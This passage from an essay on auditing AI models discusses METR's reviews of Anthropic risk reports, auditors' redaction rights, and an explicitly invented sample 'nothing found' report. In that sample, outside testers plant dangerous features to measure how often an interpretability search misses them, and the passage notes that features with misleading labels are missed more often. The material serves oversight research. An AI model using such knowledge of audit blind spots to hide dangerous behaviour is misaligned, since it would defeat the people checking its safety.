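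An audit can have the same weakness. The model can probably be safe for reasons unrelated to the search, even if the search would have missed a danger. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on limited capabilities. That reason becomes weaker as models improve, so audits have to rely more on the search.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review "relatively lightweight," and they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. They judged an argument about the evidence and did not repeat any searches. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

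In November, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR still had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, as it did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Auditors of features should have at least this right. Their most important numbers would also be easier to publish, because a count of the planted features the auditors missed gives competitors little help in building a model.

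With invented results, a report of "nothing found" could read:

> A filter selected 10,089 features from a dictionary of 1,000,000, and two people read each one, looking for six listed dangers and anything else alarming. Not counting features planted as a test, they flagged 1,450. Investigators tested all of these and confirmed no dangers. An outside organization had planted 60 dangerous features before the filter ran. The whole process, including investigation, missed 13 of them, or 22% (95% interval 13% to 34%). It missed 8 of the 20 with misleading labels and 5 of the other 40. A random sample of 500 rejected features contained no known dangers. The audit could not find dangers for which the dictionary has no usable feature. The developer had no right to veto this report and redacted nothing.

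A person deciding whether to release the model could see from this that the audit would probably have found a dangerous feature with an accurate label. It might well have missed a single dangerous feature with a misleading label, since it missed 40% of the planted features with misleading labels.
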